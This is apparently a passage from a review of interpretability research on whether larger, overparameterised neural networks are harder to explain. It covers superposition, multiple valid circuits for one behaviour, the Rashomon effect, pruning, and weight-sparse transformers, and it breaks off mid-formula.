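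A network can represent six examples that have no features in common as the corners of a hexagon, each √2 from the centre. A corner's dot product is 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour, and −1 or −2 with the other three corners. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU therefore leaves 1 for the correct example and 0 for the rest. With more examples, the corners are closer together, so the network needs larger weights to tell them apart.

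With many examples, the network instead stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the error on new data peaked, as in double descent. Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and saw the same three stages, but his networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He also varied how rare the features were and found that networks switched to storing them once each had appeared about ten times in the data.

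This gives part (b) some support if "overparameterised" means large relative to the dataset. Such a network can store individual examples, and its weights then look confusing to an analyst who expects general features. The weights aren't complex in every respect, because the polygon is simple once the analyst knows to look for examples.

A single network can also store both features and individual examples. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example and four features, in place of a fifth feature. In the training data for large language models, common words appear constantly and some passages only a few times, so these models may well contain a similar mixture.

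### Single units in real networks

The features in toy networks are known, but for practical networks researchers have to rely on people's judgements or indirect measures. The largest early comparison was *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. One reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret was that they could give more units to features that smaller models have to store in superposition.

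Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised this score. The newest architectures, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest model in the study. With computer-generated reference images, scores were lower and seemed to be lowest for the models that classified images best.

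Even the 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activity. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images. Scores dropped sharply for photographs, and almost to chance for generated images. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not how it responds to other images.

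The study is evidence that size alone does not make units interpretable. It is weaker evidence about surplus width, because the models also differed in depth, architecture and training data, and larger ones may represent more features. It also tested only single units, so it would miss an interpretable feature that a large model stores across many units.

*The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a 2026 conference abstract, says that researchers find polysemantic neurons in most deep networks, including the best language and vision models. It is difficult to measure how common these neurons are.

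*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, a small language model, that respond most strongly to each category of text. The groups for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random groups of that size. But both categories are film reviews, so a neuron in both groups may simply respond to writing about films.

A neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks looks polysemantic, but it may only be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated this confusion in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Using 407 ambiguous words, they compared neuron activity in sentences where the same word had different meanings with activity in sentences where different words had the same meaning.

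In all nine models, neuron activity was more similar when inputs shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of activity. Standard measures can therefore exaggerate superposition at every size tested, but the exaggeration may be modest. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, 6.5% of the neurons marked as polysemantic in one layer lost that label, and about 10% did on average over all layers. They regard this correction as a conservative lower bound.

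They also examined sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to describe a model's activity using a long list of directions, with only a few active at a time. In GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active directions in a layer did not distinguish the meanings of a word. A list four times as long, with 128,000 directions, gave almost the same result, so more room for features did not by itself separate the meanings.

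A single score for a whole model can also hide differences between its layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers of language models stored many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons each dedicated to a single high-level feature. A larger model could have more dedicated neurons in some layers and more superposition in others.

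None of these studies of practical models changes only the width while keeping the behaviour fixed, so they don't show that surplus width makes neurons harder to read. They also provide no sign that neurons become readable as models grow.

### Many parameters and too few dimensions

A network can have more parameters than it needs to fit its data and still have fewer dimensions than features, because the number of parameters grows faster than the number of dimensions as the network gets wider. Two neighbouring layers of width m have m² weights between them, but each layer has only m dimensions. At a width of 4,000, that is 16 million weights and 4,000 dimensions per layer.

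Whether a large language model is overparameterised in the target sense depends on the target. Telling positive from negative film reviews needs only a small part of the model, so it is heavily overparameterised for that task. But it is trained to predict all kinds of text, and almost any fact can help with that. Elhage and colleagues note that language models can give facts about these researchers and other people with only a modest public presence, though each such person probably accounts for far fewer than one in a million words or word fragments. LLaMA-2-70B has 28,672 neurons in each of its 80 layers, about 2.3 million in total. The people, places, phrases and facts that would help to predict text could easily outnumber these neurons.

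Rare features also gain the most from sharing, as the triangle shows. Elhage and colleagues think that a network with superposition probably performs as well as a much larger one without it. In their toy network, a penalty on hidden activity removes superposition but raises the loss. They suggest that models that use only some of their neurons for each input might need less superposition, because extra neurons would then add less computation. Another approach is to train with most weights fixed at zero.

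On this account, a language model has polysemantic neurons because it has too few neurons for its full task, not because it has more parameters than any single task needs. Part (b) would then have the direction of the effect wrong.

One theoretical reason to doubt that more width separates features is that a network has to compute them as well as store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of yes/no functions. A layer of width m could store the answers to exponentially many such functions, but a network of that width and fixed depth can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of them. That limit grows almost as fast as the number of weights. If trained networks came close to it, the number of features per neuron would increase with width, roughly as m/log m. But the result is only an upper limit, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues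 the number of features per dimension stayed constant.

A neuron can also appear to respond to one feature or several, depending on the inputs. If two features share a neuron but one of them never occurs in film reviews, an analyst who studies only reviews will see a neuron with a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues observed that features that tend to occur together often get directions at right angles, so a narrow set of inputs may be fairly easy to interpret. An explanation based on such a set may fail on other text, where the second feature appears and activates the same neuron.

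## Many valid explanations for one behaviour

If several circuits in a network pass the same tests as explanations of a behaviour, an analyst has no good reason to prefer one account of how the network works. Researchers nevertheless often write about "the circuit" behind a behaviour, as though there could be only one. This problem would support part (b), the claim that larger networks reach solutions that are harder to interpret, only if extra size makes it worse. It can arise in a single network whose weights the analyst knows exactly, so it isn't limited to the arbitrary weights of copied neurons.

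### Every explanation of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations one by one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They defined an explanation as an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, plus a map from each gate to a place in the network. Researchers start the search from either a circuit or an algorithm, and the team tried both.

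To start from circuits, they took every subset of neurons and connections that could form a circuit, deleted everything else, and kept the subsets that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading is valid if each gate's output follows from the outputs of the gates that feed into it.

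The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

A circuit from another XOR network of the same size shows how two readings can both be valid. Two neurons in its second hidden layer, here called P and Q, respond like this:

| Inputs that are on | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | lowest | highest |
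| Neither | middle | middle |
| Both | highest | lowest |

If the analyst sets the threshold for P just above its lowest value, P detects that the two inputs are equal. The output neuron then negates P without using Q. If the analyst instead sets the threshold for Q just below its highest value, Q detects that exactly one input is on, which is already XOR. The output neuron then copies Q without using P. Both readings pass the test, as do 22 others of the same circuit, but each leaves out something the network does, because the real output neuron combines the activations of P and Q.

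To start from algorithms, the team wrote down ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that behave like the steps of these algorithms. One algorithm computes the OR and the AND of the inputs, and answers "yes" if OR is 1 and AND is 0. If some neurons seem to carry the result of the AND step, one can test this by running the network with only the second input on, where the right answer is "yes", but giving those neurons the activations they have when both inputs are on. If they do carry that result, the answer should change to "no".

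A placement gets a perfect score only if every swap of this kind has the expected effect. The team tested two algorithms on the first XOR network and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. In the other network, 4 of the 56 formulas they tried had at least one placement with a perfect score.

### More neurons, more explanations

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of both hidden layers from two neurons to five in networks that each learned a single logic gate. The result was hard to predict because a wider network has more places where an explanation could fit, but it may also do the whole task with a small part of the network and leave the rest inactive.

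The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the algorithm search. These figures leave out networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit counts are also lower bounds, because the team skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

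This experiment changes only the width, as a fair test of part (b) should. But the number of explanations can grow simply because a wider network has more connections that don't matter. If ten connections don't affect the output, a perfect circuit can include or omit each of them, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits with no important differences. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of possible subsets from about a thousand to about a trillion.

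A second experiment avoids this objection. The team kept the width at three and trained networks on one to six logic gates at once, with one output neuron for each. Every gate had the same number of candidate circuits, however many others the network learned. The number of explanations per gate still fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that.

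The number of valid explanations therefore probably depends on spare capacity relative to the task, not on size alone. A wide network trained on many tasks may have fewer explanations for each than a network of the same width trained on only one. The experiments don't show whether a network with no spare capacity would have a unique explanation, because XOR needs only one hidden layer of two neurons and even the smallest networks in the sweep had an extra layer.

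Méloux and colleagues also checked a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its first two hidden layers have 128 neurons each, too many for a full search, but the next three have only three each. The last part of the network alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

### Circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Researchers usually treat the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component, such as an attention head or a layer of neurons, to a later one. They then search for a small set of edges that can do a task.

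Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for several circuits that do the same task. In their main task, the model is given text such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" and has to rate "Anna" as a more likely next word than "Tom". Their method learns which of about 32,500 edges to keep, favouring circuits that are accurate and small, and whose removal ruins the model's performance. After finding one circuit, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

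Two circuits found in this way had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. On eight other common test tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and the circuits' accuracies were between 91% and 100%.

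The penalty only partly explains the low overlap. In 20 runs without it, which differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 987 edges but had just 20 in common, compared with 11 in 20 runs with the penalty. Other search methods were also unstable. One gave different circuits when the team replaced the names in the sentences, and another did so when the team changed the order in which it examined attention heads.

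These percentages can be misleading, because the 11 edges shared by all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves. Three of these edges together reached 86.7%. They form a chain from the input, through the first layer of neurons and one attention head, to the output.

Even in this small core, no single edge is essential. When the team removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more, but when they removed any two, it dropped to about 31%. This is odd because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it. When the team excluded all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

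Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. A network has an enormous number of subsets of edges, so if each edge adds a small amount to the output, many subsets must have almost the same total. The proof that random networks contain ready-made subnetworks uses similar reasoning about sums of random weights. The number of subsets grows with depth and width, which suggests that larger models should have more alternative circuits. But the argument assumes that contributions add up almost linearly, and the main experiments use a single model, so they don't test the effect of size.

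### Components that take over after ablation

Some redundancy appears only when a researcher disables part of a network (ablation). Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the task with the two names, found "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 that support the correct answer, as Chen and colleagues recount. They also found backup heads that are largely inactive until someone disables the main ones. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described similar compensation as the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

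Backup components make ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose a main head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right name, and a backup head adds 0.2. If removing the main head raises the backup's contribution to 2.5, the score falls by only 0.7. An analyst who used this drop to measure the main head's importance would greatly underestimate its normal contribution.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups of this kind, because both are active when the model runs normally. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because they tested each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero. That is a far more drastic ablation than disabling one head, so backups may have become active during the test.

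The second circuit also cannot simply replace the first. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other parts of the network interfere with it when they are switched on.

### Whether many circuits are one mechanism

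Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the first sequence again, and had to copy the next word from that sequence.

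The team built versions of this task from rarer and more common words, because a model might handle the two differently. They used four frequency bands and a mixture, and extracted three circuits for each in every model, 75 in total. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band, where 1 means identical circuits. Most of the variation therefore came from the extraction procedure.

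They then added edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to the common core. On average, these edges helped the other bands 81% as much as their own in the smallest model and 97% as much in the largest. Edges that did something special for one band, such as rare words, would have helped mainly that band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

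This negative result is only convincing if the tests can detect a real difference. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. The same tests found two mechanisms in these models. The main finding is still limited because copying is a simple task and the method can't detect whether one attention head handles different features in different ways.

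The same experiments contain some of the best available evidence about size. The last column of this table gives the average overlap between repeated extractions from the same band.

| Pythia model | Width | Edges in the graph | Share of edges in a circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 |
| 160 million | 768 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 |
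| 1 billion | 2,048 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 |

Part of the fall in overlap is unsurprising, because circuits that each contain nearly a third of all edges are almost bound to share some. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters make a better comparison because they have the same number of layers, attention heads and edges. The larger one is twice as wide, and its circuits overlap less. This suggests that width makes extraction less repeatable, though the team also used a different pruning threshold for each model. The lower overlap doesn't show that the wider model has more mechanisms, since the circuits within each model appeared to be interchangeable.

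The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition examples with examples from a task about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit for both tasks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows faithfulness, where 1 means a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

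| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, which together contain 98% of its edges, even though it looks like a good explanation of both tasks.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. A behaviour with one name may therefore involve several mechanisms. This may be why Chen and colleagues found alternatives to the three-edge core only after splitting their task.

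Overlap did not reliably predict which circuits could replace each other. Median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. Researchers can't determine how many mechanisms a network has by counting shared edges alone, so they also have to test whether one circuit works in place of another.

### How much of a group of neurons matters

Researchers often demonstrate that changing a few chosen neurons changes a model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all.

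The main experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

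The whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead over the intermediate one, but for only 4 of 13 where the lead was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so the finding is tentative, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by one point. If a three-point reduction is enough to change the answer, the 12 neurons contain four separate subsets that can each change it. If it takes seven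 points, any two subsets that change the answer must share at least two neurons.

Several sets of neurons can therefore change an answer even if the model has only one way of computing it. The subsets also came from 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for their strong effects, so they don't show how many alternatives exist elsewhere in the model.

The groups transferred well to new wordings of the same question, with the ranking of all subsets by effect staying almost the same (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). On other questions, the median effect of the full group was only 9% to 18% of what was needed to change the answer.

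### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

So far the comparisons have been within one network. Separately trained networks can also have nearly the same accuracy but give different explanations, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. The name comes from a Japanese film in which, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts, a crime appears from four conflicting perspectives. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the best achievable:

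R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

Many models in a class can have a loss of at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest loss in the class and ε is the tolerated difference. Researchers use the term "underspecification" when the data and the training objective don't determine which of these models training will produce.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and the target is twice their value. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ all fit perfectly. Increasing x₂ alone has no effect on the output of the first model, raises the output of the second and lowers the output of the third. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Brunet and colleagues (2022) in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations, with opposite signs for the same input.

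This ambiguity differs from the one in the XOR network. Two networks with different sensitivity heat maps must compute different functions, even if they make the same predictions on the test data. The data don't determine which of these functions a network learns, so this problem belongs to the data sense of "overparameterised". *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations agree more as training data increases, which fits this account.

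Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much explanations change when the same architecture is trained again with a different random seed, order of examples or dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). They trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks had produced a given explanation. If it is right a fraction M of the time, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

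C = 1 − 2|M − ½|

A classifier that guesses has M = ½ and C = 1, while a perfect classifier has C = 0. For small image networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the classifier was right about 97% of the time, so consistency (C) was about 5%. The average across all the neural networks tested, including some that look for disease in chest X-rays, was about 33%. It was 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training problem is convex and has essentially one solution.

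A classifier can pick up slight but systematic differences, so explanations with low consistency on this scale may still look similar to a person. Watson and colleagues also used the classifier's accuracy on its training data, which can exaggerate the difference when an explanation has more pixels than there are explanations to compare.

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared the most important units in explanations and found that 40% to 60% of them changed with the seed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that the measured disagreement between explanations also depends on hyperparameter tuning and the choice of similarity measure. According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), smoothing makes the heat maps of two networks more alike, but also makes them less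 like the original maps.

Apicella and colleagues separated three possible causes of disagreement between explanations. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the random choices made by dropout. They then took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for an input and measured how many of the most important input features they shared.

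On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the lowest agreement between explanations, even though they produced fewer networks with near-best accuracy than the other two causes. On images, the causes differed less, and agreement barely changed when the team relaxed the accuracy limit to admit more networks. These results weaken any argument that infers the difficulty of explanation in part (b) directly from the number of good solutions in part (a). However, the team counted trained networks, not all the solutions in parameter space, and didn't vary network size.

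Near-best networks can also make different predictions for the same input. For up to half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two such networks predicted different classes, although the average accuracy was about 86%. An image counts towards this figure even if only one network in a large pool differs from the rest.

### Agreement between networks as they grow

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that wide networks have internal representations more like each other's than narrow networks do, which suggests that surplus width does not make solutions more arbitrary in every respect. Sufficiently wide networks of different widths behaved alike, as if approaching the same infinitely wide network. They agreed in their attention patterns and in which inputs had similar hidden activity. The agreement weakened slowly with longer training,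 and the gaps grew when networks overfitted a limited dataset.

Averaging is a likely reason for the agreement. One random neuron can differ greatly between two networks, but the average over m random neurons typically varies only by an amount of order 1/√m. Surplus width can therefore make the overall pattern of activity more predictable while each neuron stays arbitrary. This helps researchers who study the whole representation more than those who trace circuits neuron by neuron.

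Results for language models are mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked how attention heads that attend to the previous word develop in Pythia models with 14 million parameters or more. The larger models developed more like one another than the smaller ones did, but each larger model also varied more between training runs that differed only in their seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in models trained from four different seeds, but all four were the same size.

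The tools that produce explanations can also be larger than necessary. Sparse autoencoders, like the networks they explain, start from random weights, so researchers can train them repeatedly and check whether different runs find the same directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the directions in a list of 512 had a match in a second run, compared with 87.0% for 4,096 directions and 54.5% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average of 93.3% for a list of only 15 directions, and contrasts this with about 30% reported for large autoencoders. Some of the disagreement between explanations may therefore come from the size of the tool, even when the network is the same.

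### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the same system in different terms and give identical predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good if it lets us predict and change the network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well.

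The reply holds only if the explanations agree about every case that matters. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know all the ways the network can produce it. In GPT-2, the model still chose the right name almost every time after any one of the three core edges was removed, so an analyst who knew only one of those edges couldn't have stopped the behaviour by removing it.

An explanation can also fit the results of some interventions but not others. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. These findings fit the explanation that the 12 neurons store information about the city. But giving them the activations they have for a different city's question changed almost nothing, because those activations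 are nearly the same for every question.

Researchers who want a unique explanation can try stricter tests. The simplest is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favour of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a framework in which researchers must account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. This requirement might rule out interpretations of the XOR circuit that ignore P or Q.

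Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour also reduces the number of alternatives. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find several circuits for the task with the two names. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter requirement keeps edges that serve the general output and have little to do with the task, so some of this overlap may not concern the behaviour under study.

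*Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component in a circuit only if it is selected often enough across many random variations of the data. In an image classifier, circuits from 40 runs of this procedure overlapped by more than 95% for every class. That makes the result repeatable, but a procedure can return the same circuit each time even when other circuits would work just as well.

Researchers could also treat interchangeable circuits as one explanation, which would describe what the circuits have in common and list the parts that can vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in most of their repeated extractions, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Rai and colleagues propose a complementary step: grouping the examples that seem to use the same components, then looking for a separate circuit for each group.

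Grouping explanations that share a mechanism could change how strongly the XOR experiments support part (b). Méloux and colleagues counted individual explanations, many of which may differ only in connections that don't affect the output. If so, the median number of explanations could rise from 38 to 910,000 while the number of distinct mechanisms stayed the same.

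## Whether networks with the same behaviour can be trained to be easier to read

If surplus parameters make a network hard to read, removing them should make it easier to read, and adding more should make it harder. Most of the experiments so far trained networks only for accuracy, not readability. Other researchers have deleted weights after training, kept most weights at zero during training, or compared networks that learned the same behaviour in different ways.

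### Pruning a trained network

The simplest intervention is to train a large network, delete most of its weights, and see whether the rest are easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned the weights this way and tracked how many neurons had activity that matched a concept people can recognise. In ResNet-50, that number stayed about the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights, so pruning didn't make the network easier to interpret by this measure.

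This is expected if pruning mostly removes weights that contributed little. The remaining weights still carry out the computation that training found, and a neuron that responded to several unrelated things before pruning can continue to do so. Heat maps of input sensitivity change only if pruning changes the function the network computes.

Researchers can also prune a language model down to the parts it needs for a particular task. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that when an earlier team did this with ordinary models, the resulting circuits were too large to interpret directly.

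A pruned model can also mislead people about the original. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 5)

and x₂ is below 5 in every example that the researchers use. They can delete the second neuron without changing any output, and conclude that the network ignores x₂. If someone then enters x₂ = 8, the original network's output is higher by 3 than the pruned one's. Friedman and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in trained transformers, which they described in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their simplified versions matched the original models well on familiar kinds of input, but less well on new kinds.

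### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually raised the proportion of zeros, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still has a gradient, so it can return if a later step makes it large enough to displace another. The team also limited the model's activations, so that about one in four was non-zero.

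A neuron with only a few connections can't take part in many computations. Spreading one concept over many neurons also uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the right continuation is ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

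For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss on that task below a fixed target. They could remove parts as small as a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers through which a transformer's components pass information to one another. They removed each part by freezing it at its average activity, then counted the connections that remained.

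The team mainly compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model, with few or no zero weights) that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. To check that the sparse model needs these circuits, the team removed only the circuit's few parts, and performance on the task fell severely.

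### A circuit with nine connections

A small circuit isn't necessarily one that a person can understand, so the team interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first layer of neurons, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
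2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. But only some of the circuit's parts have a single meaning across all the training text.

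Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If each open bracket contributes 1 to the signal, two open brackets among 20 words and symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 100 they give only 0.02. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will treat long nested lists as flat ones, an error the team had not yet seen.

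The full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they cover inputs that the team had not used to find the circuit.

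However, the bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the team left out other components with 1,217 more. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things.

### More possible weights, the same number in use

Gao and colleagues made their models wider while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits, so measured by circuit size, they were easier to read despite having more parameters in total. This is the result that bears most directly on part (b), the claim that larger networks reach solutions that are harder to interpret.

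In a second comparison, the team kept the total size fixed and varied the number of non-zero weights. With fewer non-zero weights, the circuits shrank but the models predicted less well. Using more weights, rather than having more available, therefore seems to make a network harder to read.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and 10,000 of the million possible weights between them are non-zero. Each neuron in the second layer then has 10 incoming connections on average. If both layers are made twice as wide but the number of non-zero weights stays the same, the average falls to five. The wider network can still compute everything the narrower one could. There are also four times as many positions where training can place each non-zero weight, which adds about two bits of choice per non-zero weight.

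The wider models had more neurons, and training needed the extra weight positions to find these solutions. But if "larger" refers to the length of the final description, one could reasonably say the wider models were no larger, because a weight fixed at zero isn't really a parameter. The result also fits the account of superposition, because a wider network has more room to keep features apart.

Sparse models are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Computers handle large dense matrices much more efficiently than scattered non-zero weights, and the current training method leaves many neurons inactive. The team had not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match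 the most capable dense ones.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a single weight has one simple role across all the text a model was built to predict.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of texts the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a word like *called* or *shouted*". To test the rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied. Let L₀ be the original loss, L_off the loss with the weight switched off everywhere, and L_rule the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. The recovered share of the weight's effect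 is

(L_off − L_rule) / (L_off − L₀)

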